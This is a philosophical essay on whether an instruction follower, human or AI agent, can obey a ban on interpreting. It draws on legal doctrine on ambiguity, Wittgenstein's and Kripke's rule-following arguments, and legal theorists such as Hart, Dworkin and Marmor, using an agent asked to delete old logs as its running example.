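# Can an instruction follower be forbidden to interpret? Literalism and the problem of spotting ambiguity

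## The ban on interpreting and the argument against it

A literalism mandate is an order to act on the words of an instruction and not on a view of what its author meant or wanted. Lawgivers have given such orders to judges, employers give them to staff, and software developers now give them to AI systems. The usual aim is to keep decisions in the hands of whoever wrote the instruction. Legal theorists have argued for decades about whether anyone can obey such an order, and the question now has practical importance for software. Anthropic, a US AI company, warns customers that its model Claude Opus 4.7 follows instructions literally where its earlier models followed them loosely. The objection to literalism mandates is that the person or machine receiving an instruction seems to have to interpret it before knowing that it needs no interpreting.

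Suppose a company runs a software agent, meaning a language model (an AI system that learns from text and produces text) with tools for acting on a computer. An employee types, "Delete the logs and backups older than 30 days." The server holds one log and one backup for each of the past 90 days. If the age limit covers both nouns, the agent should delete 60 logs and 60 backups. If it covers only the backups, the agent should delete all 90 logs and 60 backups. English grammar permits both readings, which differ only on the 30 newest logs. An engineer may need those logs to find out why the website went down this morning. Adding "follow the words and do not interpret" to the agent's standing orders would not help it decide whether to delete them.

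### What counts as interpreting, and what counts as unclear

The agent in this example is an instruction follower, meaning any person, official or machine whose task is to act on instructions that someone else has written. A reading is one definite meaning that an instruction can have in a situation. To interpret, in the narrow sense, is to distinguish two or more readings and judge between them. In the broad sense, it is to take words to mean something, even when the follower understands them instantly and effortlessly. People who forbid interpretation can hardly mean the broad sense, since a follower that obeyed them could not read the instruction at all.

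In legal theory, Dascal and Wróblewski (1988) draw a similar distinction in *Transparency and Doubt*, separating three senses of "interpretation". The widest covers understanding any cultural object, such as a painting or a statute. The middle sense covers giving meaning to words under the rules of their language. The strict sense applies only where the meaning is doubtful and direct understanding is not enough for the purpose at hand. The old legal maxim *clara non sunt interpretanda*, roughly "what is clear needs no interpreting", concerns only the strict sense. That sense is close to the narrow one defined above, because doubt about what an instruction means is usually doubt about which of several readings is intended.

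An instruction can be unclear in several ways, and a follower that confuses them will try the wrong fix. Ambiguity means having two or more distinct readings. Sometimes it comes from a single word, such as "bat". In the logs instruction it comes from how the words are grouped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives a similar example, "superfluous hair remover", which may describe a remover nobody needs or a remover of hair nobody needs. Logicians use brackets to show which grouping they mean, but ordinary writing doesn't.

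Vagueness differs from ambiguity in that a vague term has one meaning with no sharp boundary. If the employee had typed "delete the old logs", a log from five years ago would clearly count as old and one from this morning would not. Between them is a zone where, as Dascal and Wróblewski describe it, no further knowledge of the language or the facts would settle the question. Writing "older than 30 days" removes the vagueness of "old" but not the ambiguity about the logs. Gomez Alvarez, in *Ambiguity*, offers a workable test for telling the two apart. Switching between the senses of "bank" changes the whole message of "I went to the bank", whereas "my cousin is tall" keeps much the same message wherever one draws the line for tallness.

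An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out a detail that someone must settle before the instruction can take effect. The employee did not say whether a file's age runs from its creation or its last change, or whether the agent should delete the files permanently or move them to a folder where staff could recover them. The employee's words are clear but don't settle either point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ordering filet mignon. The order doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked, which causes trouble only if the waiter brings it raw. Practically every instruction is underspecified in some respect. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an account of the rules it writes for its models, OpenAI expects agents to fill in such details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. A strict literalism mandate discourages agents from filling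 in those details.

Latent ambiguity is the hardest kind to guard against, because it appears only when someone applies the words to the facts. The standard example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, decided by the English Court of Exchequer in 1864. A seller had agreed to supply 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship, but the buyers refused it and pleaded that they had meant the October one.

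Milward, the seller's barrister, in effect took the literalist position. He argued that the contract was good on its face, that any ship called Peerless would satisfy it, and that the buyers had no right to contradict a written contract with outside evidence. Chief Baron Pollock, one of the three judges, replied that the deal was like buying wine from a particular estate when two estates have the same name. Mellish, for the buyers, granted that nothing on the face of the contract pointed to a particular ship. But he said that once it appeared that two ships called Peerless were about to sail, there was "a latent ambiguity", and the parties had never agreed on the same thing. The judges stopped him there and found for the buyers without giving reasons, so the famous phrase comes from Mellish's argument rather than from a judgment.

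In a nineteenth-century dispute over the hire of a steamboat, the US Supreme Court distinguished patent ambiguities, which are apparent on the face of a document, from latent ones, which arise from evidence outside it. Reading the cotton contract more closely would not have revealed the second ship. Likewise, the agent's instruction may seem clear until the agent lists the contents of the disk and finds two folders named "backups", one of which belongs to another team.

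### Four forms of the ban

Bans on interpretation vary in what they forbid. The simplest is a words-only ban, under which a follower may not add, extend or guess, and has no separate orders for doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes behaviour close to this, though as a tendency of the model rather than an order given to it. The model does not silently carry an instruction over from one item to the next or infer requests the user never made, so users who want a formatting rule to cover every section have to say so.

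A referral ban requires the follower to send every doubtful instruction back to its author, or to another authority, for a ruling. OpenAI asks for something milder in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) describes a user who types "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent this, the company wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The assistant therefore still judges when to ask, which a referral ban would try to prevent.

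Under a fixed-default ban, a follower in doubt applies a rule set beforehand instead of asking the user or weighing the possible readings. The rule might be "delete the smaller set of files", which in the example would spare the 30 newest logs. Two sample prompts in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* set opposite defaults. One tells the model to infer the most useful likely action and proceed if the user's intent is unclear. The other tells it to offer information and recommendations, and to leave the files alone, when the intent is ambiguous. Only the cautious prompt resembles a literalism mandate, since the other orders the model to guess. Both defaults depend on the model noticing that the intent is unclear, so a model that overlooks the ambiguity will apply neither.

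An evidence ban lets the follower consider evidence outside the text, such as drafts, letters or the author's known habits, only when the text is unclear. Lawyers call this kind of rule the plain meaning rule.

### The argument in five premises

The case against all such bans is that a follower cannot apply them without doing what they prohibit. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A follower under a ban on interpreting must treat clear instructions differently from unclear ones.
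2. So it must sort instructions into clear and unclear.
3. The words of an instruction do not settle by themselves which group it belongs to.
4. To sort an instruction, the follower must consider which readings of it are live, meaning which ones a competent reader could take seriously in the situation.
5. Considering which readings are live is interpreting.

It follows that a follower has to interpret in order to obey an order not to interpret.

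The nearest published version comes from a long dispute in Polish legal theory, which Grabowski (2015) reconstructs in *Clara non sunt interpretanda vs. omnia sunt interpretanda*. From the 1950s, Jerzy Wróblewski held that a court interprets a legal text only when it has doubts about the meaning; otherwise it understands the text directly and applies it. Maciej Zieliński held that everything needs interpreting. He complained that Wróblewski never specified whether the doubts that count are those of the judge, the litigants or ordinary citizens. A defender of Wróblewski's view could reply by making clarity relative to a given language. But Zieliński argued that someone must still determine whether a provision is clear, and whoever does that has already begun to interpret.

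The content of the bans supports the first premise. A referral ban, for instance, requires a follower to carry out clear instructions and send back unclear ones. To treat the two cases differently, the follower must somehow place each instruction in one or the other, which gives premise 2. The recognition step is the point at which the follower treats an instruction as clear or unclear. This step is easy to miss. Gomez Alvarez found that research on programs for assigning senses to words had largely overlooked it, and called for attention to the "unrecognised step" of deciding, in context, whether anything needs disambiguating.

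The cotton contract supports premise 3, since the same words would have been clear if there had been only one Peerless in Bombay. Dascal and Wróblewski generalise the point, holding that a text is clear only in relation to the situation in which it is used. Their example is the word "man". Leaving aside the unborn, whom special rules covered, lawyers did not traditionally regard the word as doubtful until machines could keep a human body functioning with no brain activity.

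Mechanical sorting also produces false alarms, because grammar allows far more readings than people intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" can mean that one driver crashes over and over again. Nobody hears it that way, but a follower that classed every sentence with two grammatical readings as unclear would send this one back for a ruling, even though it would have let the cotton contract through.

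If the words are not enough, the follower also uses the candidate readings, according to premise 4. This fits well with the usual legal definition of ambiguity, which Garner reports in *Ambiguity in Law*, that a provision is ambiguous if it is susceptible to more than one reasonable interpretation. Nobody can apply this definition as it stands without considering some candidate readings and judging whether each is reasonable. Zieliński went further, holding that only a full interpretation, which considers a provision's language, its place in the legal system and its purpose, can reveal the doubts about it. The argument does not need a full interpretation, since a glance at two candidate readings would be enough.

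Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, in an abstract reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, ask whether calling a legal text ambiguous means that the judge is uncertain about it or that ordinary readers would disagree about it. The same question arises for a follower looking for ambiguity, and the two tests can give different results. If disagreement is the test, an agent could have no doubt about the logs instruction and still have to class it as unclear, because half the engineering department would have read it the other way.

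Premise 5 is the most open to challenge because it can be read with either sense of interpretation. In the broad sense, it is true by definition but doesn't threaten the ban, since no sensible ban forbids that much. In the narrow sense, it is a substantive but uncertain claim. An agent that notices two readings of the logs instruction and then stops has distinguished the readings without choosing between them. It has still judged that both deserve to be taken seriously, and it has dismissed, probably without noticing, the reading on which logs are pieces of timber. A defender of the argument will count this as interpreting, while a defender of the ban will answer that the order only forbade choosing between readings.

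Defenders of the old maxim have acknowledged the problem. Dascal and Wróblewski say the traditional doctrine assumes, among other things, that recognising a text as clear or obscure takes no interpretation. They keep this assumption only in a weaker form, relative to the context in which someone uses the text. According to Grabowski, Wróblewski also accepted that there may be doubt even about whether a given text needs interpreting.

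### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The argument can be read as supporting either of two conclusions, and writers on both sides gain an unfair advantage by switching between them. The strong conclusion is that nobody can obey a total ban, one that forbids interpretation at every stage, including the recognition step. It requires all five premises, with "interpreting" used in the narrow sense throughout. If premise 5 is true only in the broad sense, the strong conclusion does not follow, because the follower has done something the ban does not prohibit.

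The weak conclusion is that a ban moves discretion to the recognition step. Discretion is room to choose between courses of action that the instruction does not settle. This conclusion does not need premise 5. It requires only that the words do not determine how the follower sorts instructions into clear and unclear, and that the sorting affects what happens next. Suppose two agents under the same referral ban receive the logs instruction. One classes it as unclear and asks the employee, while the other classes it as clear and deletes all 90 logs. Both can truthfully report that they referred every doubt they had. The ban has removed the choice between readings at the stage where a follower resolves a doubt, but a choice with the same consequences now occurs earlier, where it is harder to see. The five premises do not settle how much discretion moves to that earlier step.

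Zieliński's moral objection to the old maxim is close to the weak conclusion. He argued that officials gain enormous discretionary power if their own doubts decide whether a text is clear. Grabowski reports that Zieliński called one abuse of this power "interpretive opportunism", in which an authority declares the text clear and so avoids explaining its decision, when the real motive is convenience or laziness. The maxim's supporters reply that it protects citizens by making judges justify any departure from the ordinary meaning. A judge with a duty to interpret everything, they say, can use techniques the citizen has never heard of. Each side could be right about different judges. Garner observes that judges constantly discuss ambiguity but are remarkably reluctant to find any in the text before them, which fits Zieliński's suspicion. That reluctance alone does not prove manipulation, because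 a judge may have worked through the problem and no longer feel the doubt.

### The follower that never checks

Premise 1 does not hold for a follower that never looks for ambiguity and acts on the first reading it forms. Such an agent takes the logs instruction one way, deletes the files and reports that it has finished. Because it does not sort clear instructions from unclear ones, the remaining premises do not apply to it either. A words-only ban has no clause about doubt, so it gives this agent no reason to behave differently.

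Zieliński imagined an extreme version of this follower for a different purpose. He described a person who knows and reflects so little that she does not understand a legal text at all. She has no doubts, so by the old maxim she has nothing to interpret, which he considered absurd. Lech Morawski replied that only objective doubts count, meaning doubts that neither the courts nor legal scholars have yet resolved about how the law classifies a case. Grabowski replied that Wróblewski always had the judge in mind, not just any reader. Both replies defend the maxim by requiring a competent reader. But a competent reader who watches for objective doubts is sorting texts into clear and unclear, so premise 1 applies to her again.

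The escape satisfies the referral, fixed-default and evidence bans only trivially. An agent that never has a doubt complies perfectly with an order to refer every doubt, but the order has no effect on what it does. An agent could also avoid sorting clear instructions from unclear ones by treating every instruction as unclear and referring them all. It would then have to refer the employee's answer too, since the answer is another instruction, and it would never delete a file.

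A follower that never checks its reading cannot tell when it has gone wrong. According to Dascal and Wróblewski, even a text that turns out to be transparent needs at least a brief check for reasons not to take it at face value, because without one a reader can never know whether the speaker had the face-value meaning in mind. An agent that skips this check still interprets in the broad sense, as it must to act at all, but it has no second reading to compare with the first. Whether the 30 newest logs survive depends on which reading its training happened to make quicker, and the employee who typed the instruction had no control over that.

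## Whether understanding a rule always involves interpreting it

Premise 5 would be safe if nobody could follow a rule without interpreting it. An agent that acts on the first reading it forms would then be interpreting, just like one that checks for second readings. Many people have taken the view that all rule-following is interpretation from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the best-known discussion of rule-following. Wittgenstein argues with imagined opponents throughout the book, and it is often hard to tell which voice is his. The view is denied a few lines after the passage that people quote to support it.

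### From the signpost to the regress

In §85 Wittgenstein compares a rule to a signpost. The signpost does not show whether a walker who has passed it should keep to the road, take the footpath or go across country. Nothing written on it settles whether to go in the direction of the finger or the opposite way. A chain of signposts, or chalk marks on the ground, would only raise the same question again.

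English translations differ on what Wittgenstein concludes about the signpost. In Elizabeth Anscombe's translation, it leaves no room for doubt after all. In the revised bilingual edition, *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, it does leave room. The difference is smaller than it looks, because in both versions Wittgenstein corrects himself in the next sentence and says that a signpost sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes doesn't. He adds that this is an empirical matter and no longer a philosophical one. If he is right, we find out whether an instruction is unclear much as we find out whether a signpost is any good, by seeing whether people go astray.

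The harder example is in §185. A teacher trains a pupil to write number series on orders such as "+1" and "+2", and tests him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil is puzzled, points at the series and says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples is useless, since they all fit what he did. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally take "+2" as other people would take an order to start by adding 2, switch to adding 4 after reaching 1000, and raise the step by another 2 at each further thousand. He compares the pupil to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from fingertip to wrist.

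As with the cotton buyers, nothing in the words or the training revealed the pupil's problem until he reached a particular case. But there really were two ships called Peerless, and a competent merchant could have meant either, whereas no competent reader takes "+2" the pupil's way. The example shows that neither the words nor any finite set of examples excludes the deviant reading by itself, not that "+2" is ambiguous or that a careful follower should have asked the teacher about it.

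In §186, Wittgenstein considers an obvious reply, that the right step is the one the teacher meant. But when she gave the order, she can't have thought of every step, such as writing 1868 after 1866 or 100036 after 100034. She may answer that she meant the pupil to write the next number but one after every number, and that all the steps follow from that. But she and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence at each point. Wittgenstein says it would "almost" be more correct to speak of a new decision at every point than of a new intuition. Without the "almost", even counting by twos would require a fresh decision at each step, which would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to remove a follower's discretion.

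These examples lead to the regress of interpretations, which an opponent states in §198. The opponent argues that the words of a rule do not settle the next step, so something else must. Suppose it is an interpretation, for instance that "+2" means "write the next number but one". The pupil can take those words his own way too, so they need a further interpretation, which needs another in turn. The opponent concludes that whatever the pupil does agrees with the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that this is the wrong thing to say. An interpretation "hangs in the air" along with the thing it interprets and can't support it, so interpretations alone do not determine meaning.

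A literalism mandate can itself be interpreted in different ways. In §86 Wittgenstein imagines a builder's assistant who looks up written signs in a chart that shows a picture of a building stone beside each one. Somebody could add a diagram with arrows to show that the chart is read from left to right, but one can then imagine a further rule for reading the arrows. "Follow the words and do not interpret" is like that diagram, because it is one more sentence about how to take other sentences. The pupil who writes 1004 could sincerely believe he was obeying it, because as far as he can tell he was already following the words. An employer who issues the mandate relies on followers who already take words in the usual way before they read it.

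### The second half of §201

§201 begins with the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because every course of action can be made to agree with the rule. But if everything can be made to agree with the rule, everything can also be made to conflict with it, so talk of agreement and conflict is empty. People who hold that obeying a rule always involves interpreting it tend to stop at about this point in the section.

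In the next paragraph Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. He says this is clear because the argument keeps giving one interpretation after another, as if each were satisfying for a moment until the next came to mind. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule "which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that it is shown in what people call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. He grants that people are inclined to call every action under a rule an interpretation, but recommends using the word only for substituting one expression of the rule for another.

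In §198, Wittgenstein stops the regress partly by appealing to training rather than to a better interpretation. Walkers have learned to react to signposts in a certain way, and now they do. His opponent objects that this gives only the cause of their behaviour. Wittgenstein replies that he has also said that a person goes by a signpost only where there is an established custom of using signposts. In §199 he adds that there could not have been just one occasion on which just one person followed a rule. The walker's turn to the left counts as obeying the sign, and not merely as a movement the sign caused, because it belongs to a practice in which people can get signposts right or wrong.

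He also distinguishes the doubts people have from the doubts they could imagine. A man might always check for an abyss behind his front door before stepping out, and one day he might be right, but it doesn't follow that everyone else has the same doubt. According to §87, an explanation serves to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, and need not prevent every misunderstanding that somebody can imagine. A follower under a referral ban who required every imaginable misunderstanding to be ruled out would send every instruction back.

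Wittgenstein's restricted sense of "interpretation" differs from both senses that the argument against the ban relies on. It excludes silent understanding, which the broad sense includes, but it covers plain paraphrase even when the follower has no rival reading in mind. Suppose an agent writes itself a plan before acting: "Delete all logs. Delete backups older than 30 days." By the standard of §201, the agent has interpreted the employee's instruction because it has substituted one expression for another, even though it never distinguished two readings, as the narrow sense requires. An employer who wanted to forbid interpretation in Wittgenstein's sense would have to forbid the plan, which is probably the only part of the process the employer could inspect.

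### Kripke's sceptic and the quarrel over him

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the paradox its most famous modern form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out the example. Suppose someone has so far added only numbers smaller than 57 and now meets the sum 68 + 57. She answers 125. A "bizarre" sceptic asks how she can be sure that the answer isn't 5. Perhaps by "+" she has always meant a different function, quus:

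x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. If she meant plus, she should now say 125, and if she meant quus, she should say 5. She can't reply that she had told herself what to do with this sum, because she had never met it before. She also can't settle the matter by saying that she intended to apply the same function as always. She had given herself only a finite number of examples, and Kripke asks, in a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, who is to say which function that was. If she says that adding means counting out two heaps together, the sceptic suggests that by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting for small heaps and gives 5 for large ones. This is the same regress that §198 describes with signposts.

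The sceptic asks what fact about her past made it true that she meant plus, not how she knows what she meant. One candidate is her disposition, meaning what she would have answered if asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* groups Kripke's objections to this candidate under three headings. The first is finitude. Plus covers all numbers, but she has dispositions for only finitely many sums, because some numbers are too long to take in within a lifetime. The second is systematic error. A person who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers but still means plus. The third is that meaning is normative. If she meant plus, she ought to answer 125, but a disposition determines only what she will answer.

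Kripke's sceptic also rejects the other candidates and concludes that no such fact exists. Kripke then offers what he calls a sceptical solution on Wittgenstein's behalf. It describes the conditions under which people are entitled to make claims about meaning, without appealing to facts that make those claims true. Roughly, when someone's answers agree with the community's often enough, the community says that she means plus.

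This gives little support to the view that all rule-following is interpretation. In Kripke's solution, people answer "125" without hesitation and without a justification that would satisfy the sceptic. They don't first interpret the plus sign and then add. Such a community could ban interpreting, and most of its members would obey most of the time by giving the answers that came naturally.

In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), John McDowell objected that Kripke had neglected the second half of §201, where, McDowell argued, Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a mistake instead of accepting it and looking for a way to live with it. McGinn's *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* traces how McDowell identifies the mistake. In McDowell's view, people who belong to the practice of using signposts learn which way to go from the signpost itself, not from the signpost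 under an interpretation. The mistake is to think of a signpost as a mere object, a board on a stick, that cannot show which turnings are right until somebody interprets it. That assumption has two possible consequences, both bad: a regress of interpretations that ends with no meaning at all, or an imagined last interpretation, the meaning itself, which nobody can misread and which settles every future case in advance.

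A defender of literalism would like this reading to be true. McGinn sympathises with McDowell's case against explaining correctness by what most people are inclined to say, but doubts that McDowell's own view escapes the image of a rule as rails. If a trained person's understanding already settles every future step, it is hard to see how that differs from the mythology Wittgenstein attacked. McGinn points to Wittgenstein's remarks about a picture of a cube. In §139, Wittgenstein says that the picture suggests a certain use, but that he could have used it differently. His feeling that the picture forced one application on him consisted only in the fact that no other application had occurred to him.

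The disagreement affects how much weight a follower should give to having no doubts. On McDowell's account, someone with the right training who sees no problem in "turn left at the church" has grasped what it requires. McGinn's reading supports the more modest claim that one way of acting came to mind, and that people generally act that way. The agent that deletes all 90 logs could also report that only one way of acting came to mind. Neither philosopher would say that the agent's confidence made it right, but McGinn's description makes it easier to see why that confidence is poor evidence.

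Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, reads the key sentence of §198 much as McDowell does. On this reading, the rule does determine what to do, without needing an added interpretation. Child argues against Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who think that in §198 Wittgenstein gives up his earlier view that rules guide the use of words. Child answers that the passage concerns rules in general, and that its only example is a signpost. The dispute matters a good deal for the theory of language but little for the ban on interpreting, because both sides deny that interpretations give words their meaning.

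In *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, Elek Lane thinks that almost everyone in this debate has mistaken the form of the argument in §201. McDowell and many others read it as deriving an absurd conclusion from a premise, which we should then reject as false. But the supposed conclusion, that nobody can follow rules or mean anything by words, undermines itself, because anyone who states it must use words meaningfully. Lane infers that there was never a definite premise to refute. The sentence "Every sign needs an interpretation to determine its meaning" is plainly false if interpreting resembles what a United Nations interpreter does, since nobody has to interpret their mother tongue. But Lane says nobody has yet given the sentence a meaning in the grander sense that philosophers want.

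A second paper, *Excursus on Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* (Lane, 2017), shows how the grander sense comes to seem obvious. In its example, a man explains that to "gimble" is to count three, five, seven, and so on. His listeners guess that he means the odd numbers. He corrects them: three, five, seven, eleven, thirteen, seventeen. They now guess the primes, test the guess on nineteen, twenty-three and twenty-nine, and get it right. The listeners were interpreting, because the word was strange to them and they had competing hypotheses about it. The grander sense starts to seem obvious when somebody says the same of "chair" and "yes", though no speaker of English has any hypotheses about those words.

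A critic can escape Lane's dilemma by stipulating that "interpretation" covers any case of taking words to mean something. The claim that understanding a rule always involves interpreting it is then meaningful and true, but true by definition. It also doesn't start a regress, because taking "chair" to mean chair doesn't produce another sign to interpret. Lane's diagnosis fits people who start with this harmless sense and end up claiming that no text constrains its reader.

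### What this leaves of premise 5

Understanding a rule does not always involve interpreting it. The regress shows this, because a follower who needed an interpretation before every act would never act. McDowell, Child and Lane disagree about nearly everything else in §201, but none of them holds that understanding a rule always requires an interpretation. If every use of a rule were an interpretation, a ban on interpreting would forbid all obedience, including obedience to the ban. Since some uses are not, the ban makes sense for clear cases. A clerk who reads "close the office at six" and closes it at six has understood and obeyed the instruction without interpreting it, so she can also obey an order not to interpret.

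Premise 5, though, is about a follower who considers which readings of an instruction are plausible. Wittgenstein's pupil never does this; he writes 1004 without any doubt. The ban's defenders need an example of a follower who stops at a doubtful instruction without having interpreted it.

There is a good case that stopping can be a trained reaction like any other. A walker who finds a signpost twisted by the wind so that it points into a hedge can stop without first comparing two possible meanings. In §142 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that the use of a word is clearly laid out in advance only in normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful it becomes what to say. Noticing that something is abnormal looks like a perceptual skill. Child quotes a late notebook in which Wittgenstein says that people recognise normal circumstances but cannot describe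 them precisely, and can at most list some abnormal ones. If clarity is like that, a competent follower could recognise it without a complete checklist, which nobody could write.

The same is true of the instructions that the follower lets through. In a 1939 lecture that Child also quotes, Wittgenstein points to a coat and tells his students that tailors now call this colour "boo". He says the word could have 10,000 meanings, yet any student sent out for a boo coat would come back with one of that colour. It would be wrong to insist that the student must have considered all 10,000 meanings and chosen one. Wittgenstein makes the general point in §213. A row of numbers may be open to various interpretations, so doubt is possible in certain circumstances, but it doesn't follow that the person who continues the row does doubt, or even could.

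The difficulty comes when the follower has to report the ambiguity. Suppose the agent stops at the logs instruction and says only that it is unclear, and the employee asks what is unclear about it. A useful answer would be "Should I delete all the logs, or only those older than 30 days?" Each half of that question replaces the instruction with a new expression of it. By Wittgenstein's restricted definition, the agent has now interpreted the instruction twice, although it has chosen neither version. Wittgenstein seems to accept this connection between asking and interpreting. He says in §210 that if a learner has to guess what the teacher intends, that means various interpretations have come to the learner's mind, and the learner could then ask, and the teacher could and should answer.

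Justifying a doubt raises the same problem more sharply. A walker who stops at every signpost is also reacting to the signs. To say that she was right to stop at the hedge but wrong to stop elsewhere, someone has to say what else the twisted sign might have meant. Kripke's objection to dispositions applies here, because a tendency to stop determines what she will do but not what she ought to do. The walker need not explain the other meanings herself, since whoever trained her or reviews her work can compare the readings afterwards. Her own reasons may run out sooner, at the point where "my spade is turned" (Wittgenstein, §217) and she can only say that this is what she does.

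A critic of the ban will reply, correctly, that a reaction that reliably picks out instructions with two plausible readings must be sensitive to those readings, even if the follower can't list them. But a follower can be sensitive to the readings without weighing them, just as a smoke alarm is sensitive to fires without considering whether there is one. A ban on interpreting forbids only the weighing. Premise 5 is therefore unproven as a claim about what must happen when a follower notices that an instruction is unclear. It is much stronger as a claim about what the follower must do to explain or defend having noticed this.

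How much this helps a ban depends on what the ban requires when the follower is in doubt. Under a fixed-default ban, the follower applies the default and doesn't have to explain the rival readings to anyone. Under a referral ban, the follower can just say "this is unclear, please restate it", though the author then has to find the problem alone. An evidence ban gets less help, at least in courts, because a judge who consults the drafting history usually has to explain in writing why the text was not clear enough.

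### The lawyers' version

Legal theorists took up the dispute because much of the law seems to apply without interpretation. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers roller skates is debatable. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart added, in a point very close to the regress, that rules for interpreting statutes can reduce uncertainty but can't remove it, because they too use general words that may need interpreting. He explained the plain cases by their familiarity, since they recur in similar contexts and people agree about them.

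Stanley Fish, a literary scholar who also taught law, denied that any text is plain in itself. "Fish v. Fiss" (1984) replies to the lawyer Owen Fiss, who had argued that professional rules keep judges' interpretations within bounds. Fish answered that those rules are also texts that need interpreting. In his example, a coach advises a novice entering a basketball game to take only good shots. When asked what a good shot is, the coach says it is one taken close to the basket with a clear view. In the last seconds, with the team one point behind, the novice gets the ball in a crowd of defenders and holds it until the buzzer, explaining afterwards that he didn't have a good shot.

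The novice takes the coach's advice perfectly literally, and no amount of amending it would make him a player. Fish concluded that experienced players and judges rely on a practical sense of the game that no list of rules supplies. This is close to Wittgenstein's account of training and custom, but Fish describes the experienced player's immediate grasp of the situation as interpretation so settled that it goes unnoticed. For someone drafting a ban on interpretation, the label matters less than the grasp itself, because nobody can sensibly order the player to play without that grasp.

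Ronald Dworkin's objection is harder to dismiss as a dispute about words. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he held that stating the law always involves constructive interpretation, which means finding the account of past legal decisions that both fits them and shows them in their best light. Hercules, his imaginary judge of unlimited ability, uses the same method for easy cases as for hard ones, but in easy cases the answers are so obvious that nobody notices they are applying a theory. On this view, whether a driver may exceed the speed limit seems an easy question because every competent account of the law would give the same answer. Judging a case to be easy therefore already depends on interpretation, so a judge cannot skip interpretation on the grounds that the case is easy.

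Andrei Marmor argued the opposite in *Interpretation and Legal Theory* (1992), drawing directly on §201. He held that to understand a rule is to be able to say which actions accord with it. A person who had no idea whether "no vehicles in the park" covered an ordinary car would not have understood the rule. On this view, interpretation is the exception, needed only when the ordinary understanding of the language doesn't settle what the rule means. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller had asked Hart whether local patriots could mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought the example showed that even a core case requires a judge to consider the rule's purpose. Marmor replied that this confuses two questions, since one can know that the truck is a vehicle and still wonder whether a court ought to enforce the rule against it.

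That reply suits a literalism mandate well, since the mandate asks for a follower who sees what the words cover and leaves the second question to someone else. It is less effective against Dworkin, who can accept that judges feel no doubt about the speed limit and still hold that their confidence depends on a theory they would have to produce if challenged. Wittgenstein's man at the front door suggests an answer. A person might be able to defend her certainty that there is no abyss outside without having inferred it from that defence. As in the case of noticing a doubt, Dworkin's claim is more persuasive as an account of what would justify a judge's confidence than as an account of how the judge came by it.

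In "Putting Interpretation in its Place" (1994), a review of Marmor's book, Timothy Endicott agreed that law is not always subject to interpretation, but thought that a less ambitious analysis would make better use of Wittgenstein's remarks. His caution seems right. There must be some way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, but we can't infer from this whether a particular section of a tax code is a clear case. In "Legal Interpretation" (2012), Endicott argued that much of what lawyers call interpretation is something else, such as settling a matter that the law has left open. A judge who decides what counts as a reasonable time for delivery may have no doubt about what "reasonable" means. Forbidding the judge to interpret the word would not remove the need to make that choice.

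Frederick Schauer's "Easy Cases" (1985) points out that the US Constitution gives each state two senators and requires a president to be at least 35, and that courts are hardly ever asked what these provisions mean. Lawyers overestimate how uncertain the law is because they study litigation, and people seldom pay to litigate what is clear. This is very strong evidence that easy cases exist in large numbers. It also shows that most of the sorting of easy cases from hard ones happens before a judge sees the text. A 30-year-old politician reads the age requirement and decides not to run, or a solicitor tells a client that they have no case. Hardly any of these people write down their reasons.

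## What literal meaning leaves open

A defender of literalism can say that the clerk who closes the office at six has no need to interpret because she acts on the literal meaning of the words. If literal meaning always fixed what an instruction requires, premise 3 would be false, because a follower could sort clear instructions from unclear ones with a dictionary and a grammar book, without asking which readings a competent person would take seriously. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1970s about how much literal meaning fixes, and several of their best-known examples are orders.

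### Cutting grass and cutting cake

In "Literal Meaning" (1978), the philosopher John Searle argued against the idea that the literal meaning of a sentence settles when the sentence is true, whatever the context. His main example was "The cat is on the mat". Suppose the cat and the mat are floating in outer space, touching as they would on a kitchen floor, but so far from any planet that neither is above the other. The dictionary definition of "on" isn't enough to determine whether the cat is still on the mat. Or suppose the cat hangs from invisible wires, so that it touches the mat without putting any weight on it. Searle thought the sentence could still be useful in such places. Passengers looking out of a spaceship window, with their own sense of up and down, could sensibly ask whether the cat was on the mat or the mat was on the cat. He concluded that a literal meaning applies to the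 world only against a background of unstated assumptions, including gravity.

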